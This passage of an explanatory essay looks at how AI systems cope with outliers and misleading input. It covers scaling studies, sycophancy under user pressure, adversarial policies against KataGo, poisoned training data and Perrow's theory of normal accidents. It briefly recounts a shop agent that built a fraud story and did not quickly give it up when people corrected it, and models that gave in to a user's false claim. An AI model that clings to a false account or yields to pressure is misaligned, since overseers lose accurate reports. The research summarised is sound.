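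Restarts become valuable when a check detects the failed parts. If the check were perfect and the agent had one fresh attempt at each failed part, with the same chance of success, it would complete all four parts about 98% of the time. Real checks miss some failures, and a second attempt by the same model may repeat the mistake. The agent can reconsider the cause after a restart if the summary it receives contains only observations, such as "order placed on Monday, not in storage at 9 a.m.", but a conclusion such as "supplier has committed fraud" would reintroduce the original error.

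An outside supervisor has the same weakness if it knows no more than the agent. The test program's reminders contained no new information, and Sonnet fitted them into its story about a crime. A second agent built on the same model, like the kiosk's chief executive, may accept the same wrong account. Even when people told the shop agent that it was wrong, it did not quickly correct its mistake. A supervisor with access to the storeroom could report that the drinks had arrived at three o'clock, which would be hard to fit into the fraud story.

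## Whether larger, more capable or more complicated systems cope better

Agents ran Andon Labs' simulated vending business far better in 2026 than in 2025. More sophisticated systems may avoid such failures, but this comparison can't show which kind of sophistication helps, because the newer models differed from the older ones in size, training, reasoning and tools all at once. A system can be more sophisticated because its model has more parameters, because it reasons longer before each decision, or because it has more interacting parts. Studies that look at these separately find quite different effects.

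### Size and unfamiliar data

Some of the clearest evidence that size helps comes from search engines. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained search models with between 0.5 and 87 million parameters on web queries, then tested the English ones on 18 other collections. As the models grew, their loss on the unfamiliar collections fell along a smooth curve called a power law:

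loss = (M / parameters)^μ + δ

The researchers fitted the constants M and μ to their results. The last constant, δ, is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became.

Size helped less on unfamiliar data than on familiar queries. In a later analysis, the researchers combined unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks in one robustness score, and found a μ of 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for ordinary performance. If training data is plentiful, doubling the parameters therefore removes about 7% of the reducible loss on the robustness tests and 23% on ordinary queries. Doubling the data removes about 42% of the reducible robustness loss if the model is large enough to use the extra data. This fits the cyclone experiment, where the model needed examples of strong storms from at least one ocean.

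These search models are tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a 7-billion-parameter model by 10% on both measures would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. That estimate extrapolates their curve to a model 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

### A theorem about capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a mathematical reason why capacity might help. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. To make the proof possible, they use a single layer of simplified attention and tasks with a linear answer. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The expected error is then, with high probability, at most

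normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here d is the number of input variables, N is the number of examples in the context, and m is the width of an attention head, the component that compares pieces of the context with one another.

The researchers conclude that the shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of m, so a head four times as wide would tolerate twice the shift. But the ρ² term in their bound does not shrink as m grows, so the shift the bound allows grows more slowly than that and has a limit. Suppose C₁√d is 1, C₂/√N is 0.05, and the error may rise by 1. The tolerated shift is then 0.95 at m = 1, 1.71 at m = 4, 2.62 at m = 16 and 3.39 at m = 64, and it cannot exceed 4.47 unless the model has more examples.

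Head width is also a poor guide to a real model's size. The study tested 21 language models, including Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which all have equally wide heads. The researchers gave each model labelled examples, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 44% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 51% at 1.5 billion and 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (60%) than for the 7-billion one (57%).

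These shares are hard to interpret. The study describes flipping at most half of the labels, yet it reports values above 50%. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels could not pass, so part of the link between capability and robustness comes from the test's design. If most labels in the context are flipped, a model that still gives the original answers is relying on its prior instead of the examples. That is right if the flipped labels are errors, but wrong if the rule has really changed.

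### Finding a wrong sum

Size helps much more when a model can check the strange item for itself. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on finishing partly solved school mathematics problems, some of which contained a corrupted step. In one, the partial solution added 14 buttons to 42 and got 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo and recalculated it.

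The researchers used 100 problems for each kind of corruption. The table gives accuracy before and after the change for five of the models.

| Model | Parameters | One wrong sum | Superfluous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% → 22% | 99% → 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% → 39% | 95% → 97% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% → 69% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
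| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% → 89% | 98% → 97% |

Across all 13 models, the share of accuracy that a model kept after a wrong sum rose by 0.194 with each tenfold increase in size. For unnecessary steps, the share rose by only 0.006, because even the smallest models did well and had little room to improve. That test may also have been too easy, since the partial solution in the example that Aravindan and Kejriwal print already includes the final answer.

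The slopes are rough because the sizes of the closed models are guesses and the larger models also differ in their training. The three Mistral models make a better comparison because they share a maker. Their losses from a wrong sum fall from 58 points to 29 and then 8.

A model that can do arithmetic can detect a wrong sum from the numbers in the question, without needing to determine which source is reliable. The ozone team could not have found the faulty South Pole readings by calculation alone.

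### Distractors, and gains that level off

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to questions from 11 existing tests. This material was a random document, an old conversation, or a distractor that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. A system is derailed here if it lets the distractor change its answer.

Among six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy to distractors. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14-billion and 32-billion models lost nearly the same amount. The comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, because the models belong to one family and answered the same questions with and without distractors.

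Comparisons between families depend on the measure. These are average scores without distractors and with the ones that resembled the question:

| Model | Without | With | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 | 30% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 32.7 | 25.7 | 44% |

Gemini lost more points than the smallest model but a smaller share of its score, and it still finished 15 points ahead. The score with distractors is the relevant one for choosing a model to handle messy documents. gpt-oss-120b narrowly beats Gemini on that score, although it was clearly behind on clean questions.

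The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean, its overall score would fall from about 48 to 27, still a large drop of 45%.

Training can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for picking out the useful information, as well as for answering correctly, raised its score from 24.6 to 33.4 on questions with look-alike distractors. That closed about half the gap to a 30-billion-parameter model without this training, which scored 41.6.

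### When the smallest model looks the most robust

Models showed a stranger pattern when a user pressured them. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims about the climate. The models had to state which of four confidence levels US government assessments gave each claim. In one version, the user named an incorrect level and said that researchers supported it.

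Without further evidence, the Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters both scored 0% under this pressure, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 26.9%. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2%, the same as without pressure. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy under pressure was 0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion.

The smallest Gemma model appeared to resist misleading users, probably because its answers did not depend on what the users wrote. The correct label was "high" for 53.9% of the claims, so a model that always answered "high" would have scored almost the same. Such a model would not change its answer in response to a true correction either.

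The wording of the test may explain some of the zeros. The user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so it gave an instruction as well as making a claim. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters may have been capable enough to follow the instruction but not to weigh it against what they knew. Koneru and colleagues did not test this explanation. Better evidence helped the larger models. When the context included the assessment's own explanation of its confidence, Qwen2.5 32B scored 66.5% under the same pressure.

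### Consistent and erratic errors

Spending more computation on each decision can mean running a model several times and combining the answers. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance measures the part that changes. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees. A model that always answers 23 has a bias of 3, a variance of 0 and a squared error of 9. A model that answers 17 half the time and 23 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its squared error is also 9. Averaging many runs would bring the second model's answer close to 20 but leave the first model's at 23.

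The agents that kept naming PECAM1 after researchers had reversed the data erred consistently. The vending agent was erratic, making good profits in one run and selling nothing in another. Averaging across runs could not help a shop owner, who gets only one run.

The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In an artificial setting with models of different sizes, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew. This share can rise even when larger models are less erratic, as long as bias² falls proportionally more than variance. For example, if growth cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1.5, the total error falls from 10 to 2.5 while the share from variance rises from 20% to 60%.

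If the same holds for real systems, the failures that remain in large models will be harder to find by testing, because a rare collapse can be missed in many test runs, whereas a consistent misreading shows up the first time somebody tries an input that triggers it.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation by writing out more steps before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One kind of task asks a simple question about a cat and a dog but includes an irrelevant sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. But on standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

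The researchers built their five main tasks to find conditions where reasoning does harm, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use. They also tried older tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning barely lowered accuracy on those, which suggests that size and reasoning length cause different failures.

Longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy on questions with distractors, according to Lee and colleagues. Reasoning was longer and accuracy lower when the distractor more closely resembled the question, but longer distractors did not make the reasoning longer. A Qwen3 model working on the problems with irrelevant sentences gave far more attention to those sentences when it answered wrongly. These are all correlations, and a hard question can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so cutting the reasoning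 short would not necessarily have helped.

More reasoning helped in other experiments. It made agents more likely to use a planted solution on two of three tests and slightly improved counting in altered pictures. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also claim to prove that extra steps reduce the effect of a disturbance in the input, though never to zero. In their model, each step carries over at most a fraction γ of the previous step's disturbance and adds at most C times the disturbance in the input.

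The proof does not establish the benefit. By the paper's definitions, the disturbance after the first step is at most C times the original. If γ is 0.5 and C is 1, the upper bound equals the original disturbance after one step, 1.5 times it after two and 1.75 times it after three, and it approaches twice the original. The guarantee weakens with each step, although it never fails completely. An upper bound also cannot show that some effect must remain, because the true effect may be smaller.

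The paper's experiments are more persuasive. They include two models based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had learned to reason at length from a stronger model. When the instructions were reworded, this model's answers to mathematics problems had a variation score of 0.158, against 0.366 for the other model, where 0 means complete agreement. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 64.8% against 45.8%, and a model that is usually right will usually give consistent answers. Rewording an instruction is also a milder test than adding a misleading fact.

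Extra reasoning probably helps when the model uses it for checking, and hurts when it gives irrelevant material more chances to enter the argument. Longer runs also leave more time for things to go wrong, which may be why GPT-5 showed the most warning signs of collapse in the network-configuration test.

### Superhuman players and unfamiliar positions

The board game Go can be used to test systems far more skilled than humans. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the game it lost, AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's move 78, a surprising play in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% then, and the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87.

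A likely cause is the way AlphaGo searched. It looked furthest ahead along the moves that its network rated as probable for a strong player, so it could examine an excellent but improbable move too briefly. For several moves the program failed to account for a danger already on the board, then played a series of weak moves as its position collapsed.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) provides much stronger evidence of a general flaw than one loss to a great player does. The researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, a later program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, though it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. In its best-known method, the cyclic attack, it lets KataGo's stones form a ring and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo fails to defend in time. Human experts learned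 the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The method also worked against other strong programs that the attacker had never trained on, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

Attempts to repair the Go programs have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training on attack positions that people had constructed, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again cyclic. The programs had learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general danger, and Waymo's correction for closed freeway lanes may have been too narrow in the same way.

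### Average performance and the worst case

KataGo can be superhuman and still easy to beat because its average win rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the dangerous kind of ring appears in one ordinary game in a million, and KataGo always loses that game, its overall win rate falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points. But an opponent who can create the ring at will wins nearly every time.

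Improving average performance therefore does not reliably improve the worst case. In the search-engine study, larger models did steadily better on unfamiliar collections, but their resistance to deliberate attacks fluctuated too much to fit a power law. Resistance did follow a smooth curve after the researchers trained the models on attacked documents. This does not show that the improved models would resist new attackers, because Liu and colleagues did not report training any against them. Attackers trained in this way defeated the repairs in Go. Larger language models were also no better protected against poisoned training documents.

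Most outliers, such as floods and broken sensors, do not come from an opponent aiming at a system's weakest point, so the Go results overstate the danger from ordinary rare events. An average score understates that danger because it gives those events almost no weight. For a system without opponents, a fairer test would measure performance separately on each known kind of rare event, as the weather researchers did with record temperatures. This test would still miss kinds that nobody has thought of.

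### More parts, more ways to interact

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He identified two properties that are dangerous in combination. One is interactive complexity, where small failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where each part affects the next too fast for anyone to intervene. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, since five parts can interact in 10 pairs and 20 parts in 190, not counting larger groups.

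On this view, a safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was off because it could have interfered with Uber's system. Waymo's remote assistants, another safeguard, became a bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut.

Language-model agents provide a more controlled comparison. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a document search and a calculator, along with a program that let them plan over several steps. This improved scores on clean questions, but when any of the three kinds of distractor was present, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers think the agents trusted misleading text, carried conclusions from it into later steps, and then ran searches based on those conclusions, which brought in more irrelevant material. This resembles Perrow's account, though the study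 did not separate the effect of the tools from that of planning over several steps. Even on clean tasks, an extra tool can have a less obvious drawback. For example, a file editor raised agents' success but made them less likely to use solutions they had come across.

The usual reply to Perrow is that extra parts can also catch one another's failures. If two detectors each miss 5% of dangerous inputs and fail independently, only 0.25% get past both, and a third like them cuts that to about 0.01%. This is a strong argument for redundancy when the failures are independent.

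Shared causes of failure remove most of the benefit of adding detectors. Suppose each detector misses 5% of dangerous inputs, and a fifth of those misses have a common cause, such as dirt on a window that all the cameras look through. Two detectors then both miss about 1.2% of dangerous inputs, and adding a third lowers this only to about 1.0%. Extra detectors also increase false alarms. If each detector gives a false alarm on 5% of safe inputs, independently of the others, and any alarm stops the car, a car with three detectors stops on about 14% of safe inputs.

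Several copies of one language model provide poor redundancy because they share their training and may all read the same misleading document.
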